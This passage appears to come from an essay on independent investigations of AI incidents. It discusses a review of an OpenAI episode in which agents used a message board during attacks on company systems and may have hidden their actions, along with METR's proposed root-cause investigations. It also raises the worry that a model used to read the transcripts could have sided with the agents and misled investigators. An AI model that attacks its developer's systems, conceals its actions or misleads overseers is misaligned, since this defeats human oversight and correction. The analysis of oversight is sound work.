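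The wider set mattered because OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for steps in the attack, so they could not show how many agents saw the message board and did not take part. With the later data, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

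OpenAI also supplied about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the internal model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

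The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The official period was 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, the attacks on its systems after 13 July, or the message boards that agents had used in training since May.

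OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other information that was not already public. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report contained more than 100. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not explain, and they wrote that it had not.

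Critics said that three people were too few and the questions too narrow. Some refused to call the report independent, since OpenAI controlled the data, the redactions and any future invitation. Critics also objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because about 5 per cent of the agents involved were instances of that model. METR shared this concern. It found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

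The criticism of the report's scope is fair, though much of the evidence for it comes from the report itself. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to correct gaps they had found, which a company that wanted only a favourable headline would be unlikely to do. The report provides good evidence about the agents' conduct that week and almost none about OpenAI's management.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

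METR had asked for much more just before this work began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its proposal. Developers would log every case in which an agent clearly acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. In a report published in May, METR had counted 44 such incidents at major developers.

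An investigation would first establish what the models did, what safeguards were in place, and whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the planned fix addressed it. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects the full investigation to take weeks or months, with a shorter inquiry first to give the public the basic facts.

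The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of that shorter kind and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern or how much further the agents would have gone.

METR's questions mostly concern the model. The Columbia investigators also asked which managers had heard the engineers' requests and why they did nothing. That half of their report led to the independent technical authority. An investigation of an AI incident should also ask such questions about managers, for instance about the decision of 27 June.

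### Dependence, secrets and enforcement

An outside evaluator that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism. METR writes that it knew a harsh process could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

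Refusing payment removes only part of this dependence. Longer agreements would help, because a company that wants to end one early has to do so publicly. It is also better to settle terms before an incident than to negotiate them while the company is in trouble. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions that a developer could manage legal risk with an exit clause that lets it withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause would undo much of the benefit unless the evaluators could at least announce that the developer had used it. Only a legal duty, such as the annual audits that Illinois will require, removes the company's choice over whether to let in outsiders at all.

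The companies' worries about security have some basis. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model could do far more damage. Working on site reduces this risk because evaluators can use company computers in a locked room and leave without copies.

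Evaluators may also take what they know to a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and a similar rule could cover evaluators' work for rival developers. An evaluator bound by such a rule might pose less risk than an employee who can join a competitor immediately.

A published finding may not change what a company does. METR can tell the public that Anthropic ignored a warning, but it cannot make Anthropic act on the warning. Giving evaluators a veto would make them share responsibility for every release they allowed, and it would give companies a strong reason to show them less.

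The companies could give findings more force by using existing powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. If evaluators had a standing right to send it any serious finding that management had left unresolved for, say, ten working days, the committee would have to consider the evidence and decide whether to act. Anthropic's trust receives risk reports but cannot ordinarily stop a release, so the same right would achieve less there unless Anthropic also gave the trust more power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators eventually be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the board also fails to act.
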